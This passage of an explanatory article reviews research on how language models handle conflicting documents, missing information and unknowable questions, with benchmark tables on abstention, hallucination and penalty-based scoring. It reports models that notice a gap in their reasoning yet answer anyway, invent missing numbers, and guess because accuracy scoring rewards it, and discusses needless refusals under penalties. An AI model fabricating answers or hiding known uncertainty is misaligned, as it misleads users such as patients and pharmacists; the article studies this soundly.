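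If no such difference explains the disagreement, a good answer gives more weight to the stronger evidence, such as a randomised trial over a preliminary experiment. That doesn't work when the disagreement is about values. Yang and colleagues give the example of whether social media companies should verify their users' identities, where some sources put safety first and others privacy. In such cases, the answer should present both sides. If none of the documents addresses the question, the answer should say so.

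### A benchmark of conflicting research abstracts

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested most of these choices on 3,602 biomedical questions. Each question comes with two to four research abstracts from the PubMed database, about 930 words in total. Every model receives the same abstracts, so the results don't depend on how well it searches. The questions fall into four groups:

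- *Compatible evidence* (1,440 questions): the findings agree or complement each other, and the answer should combine them.
- *Apparent conflict* (901): the findings seem opposed, but the conditions of the studies explain why. The question names a condition, such as a type of cell, and the answer should give the result for that condition.
- *Substantive conflict* (780): the findings are opposed and nothing in the abstracts reconciles them. The answer should choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing evidence as a limitation.
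- *Insufficient evidence* (481): the abstracts don't establish the relationship in question. For example, the question asks how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts report how prolactin affects sodium. The answer should point out the gap.

One question in the substantive group is about how ANP, a hormone that the heart releases, affects renin, an enzyme that helps raise blood pressure. Studies of rat kidneys and slices of kidney tissue report that ANP stimulates renin, while other rat studies report that ANP inhibits it. The reference answer is inhibition. A response agrees with the reference if it mainly concludes that ANP inhibits renin and lists the opposite findings only as a limitation. The answers "ANP can stimulate or inhibit renin, depending on the experiment" and "ANP stimulates renin" both fail, although two of the four abstracts support the second.

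The November 2026 study tested eight models. Each model first had to identify the type of evidence. In separate runs, it answered the question once without help and once with a prompt that stated the type of evidence and the rule for handling it. Another model then judged whether each answer followed the rule and whether its conclusion matched the reference.

Identifying the type of conflict was itself hard for the models. On average, they recognised 50.6% of substantive conflicts and classified 34.9% as apparent. They also classified 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible evidence. Some of these answers are defensible. For example, a reader of the ANP abstracts might suspect that kidney slices behave differently from other preparations, which would make that conflict only apparent.

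The first column of the table shows how often each model identified the type. The other columns show how often its conclusion agreed with the reference when the prompt stated the type and the rule. All values are percentages.

| Model | Identified the type | Compatible | Apparent | Substantive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.9 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 12.3 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.1 | 89.3 | 77.3 | 4.1 | 99.0 |
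| Gemma-3-27B | 50.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 | 7.4 | 57.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 57.4 | 85.6 | 80.8 | 10.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.7 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 9.6 | 99.8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 75.1 | 95.1 | 93.0 | 13.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 79.0 | 96.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.4 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 33.9 | 99.8 |

The last four models agreed with the reference on 92–100% of the questions outside the substantive group, but on only 4.1% to 33.9% of substantive conflicts. Stating the type and the rule led the models to choose somewhat more often, and the share of answers that met the behavior requirement rose from 5.0% to 15.1%. But agreement with the reference barely changed, from 12.9% to 13.8%. The answers also became slightly worse in other ways, with more of them containing internal contradictions or claims that the abstracts don't support.

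An automated check sorted the 5,376 answers that disagreed with the reference on substantive conflicts. In 69.2% of them, the model gave no preferred conclusion. In 15.2%, it chose a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supports, and it misread the evidence in only 1.5%. Refusals to choose made up a smaller share of failures for the two strongest models, at 39.8% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 31.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

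DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the answers, although it had also helped build the dataset and was one of the models tested. Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded a sample of 144 answers about substantive conflicts and was more lenient, finding that 23.6% agreed with the reference, compared with DeepSeek's 14.6%, but the score is low with either judge. However, most of the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and reasoning might well help a model weigh one study against another.

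### Is hedging an error?

There is a good argument for counting a refusal to choose as a failure. A doctor who asks whether a treatment works gains little from a list of studies for and against it, especially if one is a randomised trial and the others are preliminary. Zhang and colleagues kept only conflicts in which the reviewers considered one conclusion clearly better supported.

But the scoring rule counts a refusal as a failure "even if scientifically defensible", and the reference answers are less certain than they may seem. An AI agent, rather than experts, drafted one candidate answer for each relevant abstract, an algorithm ranked the candidates, and two reviewers accepted or rejected the result. A reviewer who would have hedged when writing an answer from scratch may still accept a reasonable proposal. The two reviewers made the same decision in about 88% of cases, but largely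 because both accepted most proposals. The published counts imply a Cohen's kappa of no more than about 0.4.

For one question, the reference answer was that a variant of the gene MTHFR raises the risk of colorectal cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that the variant lowers the risk, citing a review and a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) from the supplied abstracts. Support from such sources is normally a good reason to prefer a conclusion, but the answer was marked wrong. The ranking algorithm gave original research slightly more weight than reviews, though it is unclear whether this affected the reference answer.

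Across all eight models, 862 answers agreed with the reference and 815 chose a different conclusion that an abstract supports, so when the models committed to a conclusion, they agreed with the reference only about half the time. Either they weigh studies poorly or many of these abstracts don't settle the question, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. Committing more often at the same rate of agreement would have added about as many disagreements as agreements.

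The prompt may also have discouraged models from choosing, because it told them not to use "quality rankings", which a model could take as a ban on comparing the strength of studies. Zhang and colleagues tried a clearer wording on 100 questions, explicitly allowing comparisons based on what the abstracts report. The number of answers that agreed with the reference rose from 6 to 9, which could be chance. But they tested only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that agreed with the reference least often, and stronger models might have gained more.

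Other tests reward the opposite behaviour. Liu and colleagues' ConflictScore measure would penalise "ANP inhibits renin", because some abstracts contradict it, and would accept a sentence that reports both findings. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) uses 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. One of the five possible answers is "uncertain effect", so declining to choose is sometimes correct. The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. The models were generally overconfident, and none was sceptical enough of weak studies.

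Ignoring the quality of studies may explain why some models hedge too much in one test and too little in another. A model with this weakness will list a trial and a preliminary experiment side by side when they disagree. It will also accept the result of a small, poorly designed trial when nothing contradicts it.

A model can sometimes take a position and acknowledge a conflict in the same answer. Liu and colleagues describe how Perplexity answered the question "Should we all get vaccinated?" with an unqualified yes, although some of the pages it had found listed exceptions. An answer that recommends vaccination in general and names the exceptions takes a clear position that all the pages support. In the ANP question, by contrast, the two findings can't both be the main conclusion, and an answer that reports only that ANP inhibits renin oversimplifies the abstracts' findings. Models in Zhang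 and colleagues' test rarely chose a side, but only some of their refusals were mistakes.

### Conflicts with a known answer

A model's choice is easier to judge when evidence outside the supplied documents establishes the right answer. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) pairs web pages that give opposite answers to 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?" It contains 920 combinations of a question, a page with the right answer and a page with the wrong one. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models tested. Each model in the second and fourth rows is a medical version of the one above it.

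| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

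The right answer is "no" in 73.5% of the combinations, so a model that always answered "no" would have beaten three of these six models when they were given both pages. GPT-4o did better with two contradictory pages than with none, whichever page came first, so it must have been able to judge between them to some extent. The four smaller models all did worse with both pages than with neither.

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reported on newer models and a wider range of conflicts. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 items, and just under half of them have a single right answer. These cover three kinds of conflict:

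- *Temporal*: each document was true at some point, and the question asks about a particular time. GPT-5 did best, at 68.0%.
- *Misinformation*: some of the documents are false. GPT-5 again did best, at 61.5%.
- *Inferential*: different lines of reasoning lead to incompatible conclusions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, at 44.3%.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.5%, 27.5% and 24.8% on the same three kinds. A model that did well on one kind did not necessarily do well on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7% on temporal conflicts but only 38.6% on misinformation, where the much smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 51.8%. GPT-5 had written some of the false documents, which may have affected its score on them.

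The inferential score is less impressive than it looks, because many of those questions have only three possible answers (true, false or uncertain) and guessing would get a third of them right. One is whether the Czech choral conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. According to the evidence, he published a book on Gregorian chant and authors of such books are often enthusiastic about music, but a scholar's interest in chant can also be historical or religious. The right answer is "uncertain", so a model that picks either side is wrong.

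#### Medicines and outdated abstracts

Old research is a common source of contradictions in medicine. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tested its effect on language models' answers about 1,476 medicines on the Australian market. They asked six standard questions about each medicine, such as what it is for and what side effects it has, 8,856 in all. Five models answered from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and the researchers compared the answers with the official patient leaflets.

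For each question, a program selected up to five abstracts in one of three ways: those that best matched the question, those that most contradicted the other search results, or those that least contradicted them. The main measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words an answer shares with the leaflet. The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 18.2% when models got the most contradictory abstracts instead of the best-matching ones. Its table gives a smaller drop of 12.6%, from an average of 0.131 to 0.114.

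Most of that drop probably has little to do with contradiction. The average was already down to 0.118 with the *least* contradictory abstracts, presumably because they too matched the questions less well. With the most contradictory abstracts, it was only about 3.5% lower. The study never varied the age of the abstracts alone, so it can't show how much harm outdated research does. Like other word-matching metrics, ROUGE-1 also gives lower scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the leaflet.

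### Do medical models do better?

Extra medical training made MedGemma slightly better at settling medical conflicts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. It identified the type of evidence 7.4 points more often than Gemma-3-27B, the general model it is based on. It also agreed with the reference 8.3 points more often on apparent conflicts and 3.2 points more often on substantive ones.

However, Qwen3.5-9B, a general model a third of MedGemma's size, agreed with the reference on 69.9% of all questions, compared with 63.8% for MedGemma. Nearly all of this gap comes from the questions with insufficient evidence, on which MedGemma and Gemma both did poorly.

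HealthContradict seems to make a stronger case for medical models. Meditron3-8B beat Llama 3.1 8B, its general counterpart, by 21.1 points when given the correct page and by 23.0 points when given the incorrect one. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues conclude that medical training helps a model use correct texts and resist false ones. The other pair of models in the table supports only the first claim. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B did 10.9 points better than its general counterpart with the correct page, but 13.2 points worse with the incorrect one.

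The format of the prompt may explain much of the Llama result. Llama's accuracy oddly fell from 77.9% to 70.0% when it received a page with the right answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) presented the same 920 combinations as chat messages, the format these models were trained to use. Llama then scored 82.8% with the correct page, and Meditron3-8B's lead shrank to 7.6 points. With the incorrect page, the lead was 8.6 points.

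Medical training doesn't help reliably elsewhere either. Polzak and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the Cochrane questions. In the Australian study, Med-LLaMA3-8B scored about the same as the general-purpose Falcon3-7B when given the best-matching abstracts (0.156 and 0.154), but lower when given the most contradictory ones (0.134 and 0.148).

### The advantage of coming first

A model's answer can depend on which document comes first, not only on the evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy on HealthContradict was 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second. Results for the small models in that study were mixed, but all six open-weight models that Han and colleagues tested were more accurate with the correct page first, by 11.1 points on average. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model.

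On average, the models changed 18.6% of their answers when the order of the two pages was swapped. They sided with whichever page came first in about 15% of cases, and with whichever came second in about 4%.

The models could be very confident in opposite answers, depending on which page came first. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with a probability of almost 100% when the correct page came first, and no with the same confidence when it came second. The two pages may not conflict, since exercise raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood, according to one, but doesn't directly lower cholesterol, according to the other. The test allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model couldn't explain this.

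Yang and colleagues found the same preference in summaries, which should take every document into account. They estimated each document's influence by leaving out different documents and measuring how much less probable the summary became. When documents described different people or things with the same name, the first one accounted for 69.0% of the influence on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, although there were about three documents on average. Its share was 38.4% for documents that gave different levels of detail and 35.0% for those that expressed opposing views, compared with roughly 20% under an even split in both cases. All seven models favored the first document, and the activations inside the two models the researchers examined showed the same bias.

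The preference doesn't extend to every kind of conflict. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical function, in different formats, and asked for a result. Models followed the second description 51.3–54.5% of the time in five of the six format pairings, and 67.9% of the time in the sixth, where the two formats were about equally convincing to the models. In Kurfalı and Östling's test with three invented capitals, repetition had a more consistent effect than position.

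At least one newer model seems less sensitive to page order. Qwen3.5-9B did only 2.1 points better with the correct page first, a difference that could be due to chance, while Phi-4 did 19.3 points better. Even so, reversing the pages changed 11.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers. The changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so comparing only the two accuracy scores would miss them.

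## Admitting ignorance

Unlike the yes-or-no test about exercise and cholesterol, most conversations leave a model free to say that it doesn't know. The best way to say so depends on what is missing:

- *A fact the model never learned.* The answer exists, but not in the model's memory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with a request to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.
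- *Enough evidence.* A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.
- *Any answer at all.* Nobody knows whether there is life on other planets, and a battle that never took place has no date.

A search can supply a person's birthday, and a dog's owner can supply its weight. An imaginary battle has no date to find, so the model should explain that the battle never happened. Saying only "I don't know" is fine for the birthday, but it isn't much help with the dog's weight, because the model could ask the owner.

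Models also decline requests for safety reasons. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) recommends scoring these refusals separately, since a model that is only following a policy could otherwise appear to be admitting ignorance.

### Calibration

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and is 90% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of the other 50. If it is calibrated, it gets 45 right in the first group and 30 in the second. If it gets only 35 and 25 right, it is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second. The average gap, here 15 points, is the expected calibration error.

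A calibrated model can still fail to identify which answers to withhold. If it is 75% sure of every answer and gets 75 out of 100 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence estimates don't help it find the 25 mistakes. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a model's estimates separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one it can't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

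### Early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. Each model answered a question and was then asked whether the proposed answer was true. When the largest model rated an answer as more likely true than false, that answer was right far more often than its answers in general.

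They also trained the models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the model was trained to predict a two-thirds chance of success. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing stories. It also predicted a low chance of success on nearly all the stories, including those it could complete. The model may partly have learned which questions are hard in general, but two models of similar ability were each somewhat better at predicting their own successes than the other's.

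One test gave an early sign that models have trouble abstaining. Accuracy fell sharply when researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The largest model chose that option too rarely, even after seeing examples.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models recognize questions that nobody can answer. Its dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 unanswerable questions, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, and 2,337 similar questions that Wikipedia can answer. A program judged whether each response expressed uncertainty by comparing it with a list of sentences that do. Of 20 models, GPT-4 did best at identifying the unanswerable questions, with an F1 score of 75.5%, while two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. Calling every question unanswerable would score about 47%.

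The comparison with people is rough, because GPT-4 and the volunteers each answered only 100 questions. SelfAware also counts any expression of doubt about an answerable question as a mistake. GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of the answerable questions correctly, so doubt would often have been justified. The test therefore measures how well a model identifies a certain type of question more than how well it identifies the limits of its own memory.

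### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. They involve missing evidence, unknown answers, false premises, matters of opinion, unclear requests and facts that may have changed since training. Some are mathematics or science problems with the information before the final sentence deleted. The main measure is recall, the share of all these questions on which the model abstains. Pointing out a false premise or asking for the missing detail counts as abstaining.

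The 20 models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

To test the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics, the subject their training had targeted. When a problem left out a necessary number, they often made one up and used it to solve the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to complete problems more accurate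 but did not help it abstain, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less.

Two pairs of models are thin evidence, and the judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. But a later study points the same way. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people, although the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The human results come from 83 participants and just 24 questions, and the participants first saw an example of each kind of question.

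The effect of longer reasoning is less consistent. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied o1's reasoning effort, and in a test described below, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fabricates less at medium effort than at low. Training a model to reason therefore seems to harm abstention more than letting it reason for longer does.

### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models often detect that information is missing. In experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally recognized whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it wasn't.

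In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (May 2026), Gu, Li and colleagues measured detection and abstention separately. They gave models mathematics, science, history and medical questions with a necessary detail removed. Another model checked whether they recognised in their reasoning that something was missing, and whether they abstained in their final answer.

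| Model | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained, of those that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |

Both models therefore gave an unsupported answer in about 60% of the cases where they had noticed a gap. They also missed the gap about half the time, so even if they had abstained whenever they noticed one, they would still have answered about half of these questions.

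Prompting the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information raised abstention to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and 65.8% for Qwen, so they evidently could abstain more often than they did by default. Most models in the last section's biomedical benchmark also handled insufficient evidence well when the prompt pointed it out.

A reader who sees only the final answer misses any doubt expressed in the reasoning. For example, a model asked how much medicine to give a dog might note that the dog's weight is missing, assume 20 kg, and reply "Give her 100 mg." That dose is right for a 20 kg dog but four times the prescribed dose for a 5 kg terrier. Stating the assumption would at least let the owner catch the error.

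### Asking about things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on 62,411 invented terms and names, so any information a model gives about them must be made up. A program recombined parts of real terms and names to produce inventions such as "levamisole dermatitis", "Octave of Florian" and "Delta Air train crash", then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

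Each question asks whether the thing exists, or assumes it does and asks what it means, when it began or where it happened. The hallucination rate in this test is the share of all responses that don't abstain. The table shows this rate as a percentage for some of the 23 models on a set of invented medical, scientific and legal terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
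|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low effort) | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b (medium effort) | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

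Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted invented terms as real 6% of the time when asked whether they existed, but explained their meaning 42% of the time when the question assumed they did. As with contradictions between documents, a model can do much better when the question points to the problem. Newer models were not always better, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all three questions that assume the term exists.

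When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining responses by hand and found that 17% still contained a false claim about something else, such as invented details about a real accident.

They conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but their test is weaker evidence for this than the paired comparisons in AbstentionBench. Their reasoning models mostly come from different families than the ordinary ones, and the ordinary Gemma 3 12B did worse than every reasoning model. The improvement of gpt-oss-20b at medium effort is also somewhat uncertain, because the model often ran out of space before finishing at that setting, and the rates leave out unfinished responses.

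Larger models were not reliably better at admitting ignorance. Llama 3 explained invented terms 26% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 51% of the time with 70 billion.

Users seldom ask about things that don't exist, but they do ask about rare things, and models treat the two alike. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented things correlated strongly with those on rare real things (0.78) and only weakly with those on common ones (0.31). Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstain correctly, probably because the search finds nothing. Search helps less with a rare disease, since it may return a few pages that the model misreads. Some hospitals also can't allow a model to search.

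### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that some false statements result statistically from the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

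Training after pretraining could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it often doesn't, because most tests reward guessing. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from a guess and none from abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give less credit for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with some false details.

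#### A scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. A tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 0.75/0.25, or 3.)

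Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. The table shows its expected total score.

| | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scoring | 66 | 54 | 0 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points | −36 | 36 | 0 |

Accuracy scoring favors the model that guesses, although 28 of its 40 guesses are wrong. With the penalty, those guesses cost it 72 points.

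Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because different uses call for different amounts of caution. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may want the model's best guess, but a pharmacist checking a dose doesn't. A model given the threshold can suit both. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, since developers mostly compete on the main benchmarks.

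#### How much do tests explain?

The argument shows which strategy is best for a test-taker, but not that models guess because of it. The most direct support comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved in most situations during the early stages but got worse in the last stage, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. That reward works much like accuracy scoring.

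Models from companies that compete on the same benchmarks differ widely in how often they guess. In tests from late 2025, described below, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in 81% of the cases where it didn't give a right one, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. This difference suggests that a developer can make a lot of progress without benchmark reform, which Ravikumar calls necessary, though not sufficient, for fixing the problem.

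### Do penalties breed needless refusals?

A model that loses points for mistakes might refuse questions it could have answered correctly, but the scoring rule discourages this. In the example above, refusing a question with a 90% chance of success forfeits 0.6 points on average, and refusing every question forfeits all 36. An underconfident model would also forfeit points. If it estimates its chance of success at 70% when it is really 90%, it will refuse to answer at a threshold of 0.75 and score 0 on questions that would have earned it 36 points.

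The concern is more serious for tests that measure only how often a model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B were among the best at abstaining in PhantomBench, but they also tended to abstain more on common, real things. Whether training makes models answer fewer complete questions seems to depend on the method. When Gu and colleagues rewarded correct abstention and penalised refusals of complete questions, their two models still answered 99% of the complete questions. A stricter method made the models abstain more often when information was missing, but they answered only 92% and 95% of the complete questions.

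Whether a refusal is needless also depends on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a model with an 85% chance of being right should abstain, though many users would prefer an answer with a warning. Scoring responses only as right, wrong or abstained has no category for hedged answers such as "probably 12 March, but check".

### Where the newest models stand

The company Artificial Analysis runs a closed-book test that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. The prompt tells the model to answer only if confident. A response can be right, partly right, wrong or an abstention, and the test reports three figures:

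- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- *Hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the responses that are not fully correct. (PhantomBench uses the same term for a share of all responses.)
- *The index* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It is equivalent to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 0.5.

Accuracy measures how much a model knows, and the hallucination rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't know. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 45, its accuracy is 40%, its hallucination rate is 25% (15 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly), and its index is 25.

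The table combines the original results with later ones from the company's leaderboard. The values marked "about" were calculated from the published figures and the definitions.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *November 2025* | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
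| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| *Earlier 2026 leaderboard* | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% | 43 |
| *Version 1.1, December 2026* | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | at most about 66% | under 5% | 4% | at most 64 |

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest on the index of 36 models. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher because it guessed less often.

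On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and index. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions are unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1. But most of the progress since Claude 4.1 Opus comes from knowing more. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give a fully correct answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

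Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. They answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2 but almost never give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%.

A harsher penalty would change the ranking. If each wrong answer deducted 3 points, Fable 5.2's index would fall from 67 to about 43, and a Gemini 4 model that answered more than about half of the questions correctly would overtake it. Fable 5.2 might also guess less if the prompt stated the harsher penalty. The index therefore suits a user for whom a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good. Someone checking drug doses should give more weight to the hallucination rate.

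OpenAI's models are harder to place. On Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had an index of 44, one point above Fable 5.1. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so it must have given slightly fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has the three highest scores, each at a different effort setting.

The Claude results are labelled "Default Fallback", which means that an older Claude model may have answered some of the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran a different set of tests on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

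### When ignorance meets a conflicting document

A model that is unsure of its memory can't use it to judge a document. In the worked example on telling an update from a falsehood, the document's answer had a final probability of 15% when the model was 98% confident in its memory, and 79% when it was 60% confident. A model that is 98% confident in memories that are right only 60% of the time will therefore give the document's answer 15% instead of 79%, and reject most valid corrections. A model with the opposite fault, 60% confident in memories that are right 98% of the time, will accept most errors in documents.

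The danger is greatest with rare facts. PhantomBench suggests that models tend to make up answers about rare things, and Jeripity Venkata found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted false sentences more often when the subject was obscure. A model may accept a forged page about a little-known disease because it has nothing to compare the page with.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were more confident that they could answer a question when the prompt included relevant source material. This is appropriate if the source is reliable, since the model can answer more questions with it. But if the model can't check the source, it should be no more confident in the answer than in the source. In that case, it would do better to write "according to this page" than to state the claim as fact.

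## What happens inside the model

Reasoning models sometimes write that a detail is missing and then answer anyway. When documents contradict each other, the models often don't mention it. If a reply gives only one of two conflicting dates for the council's bus meeting, such as 12 May, we can't tell whether the model detected the contradiction. A model that misses contradictions needs to get better at comparing documents, while one that detects them only needs to use that comparison in its answer.

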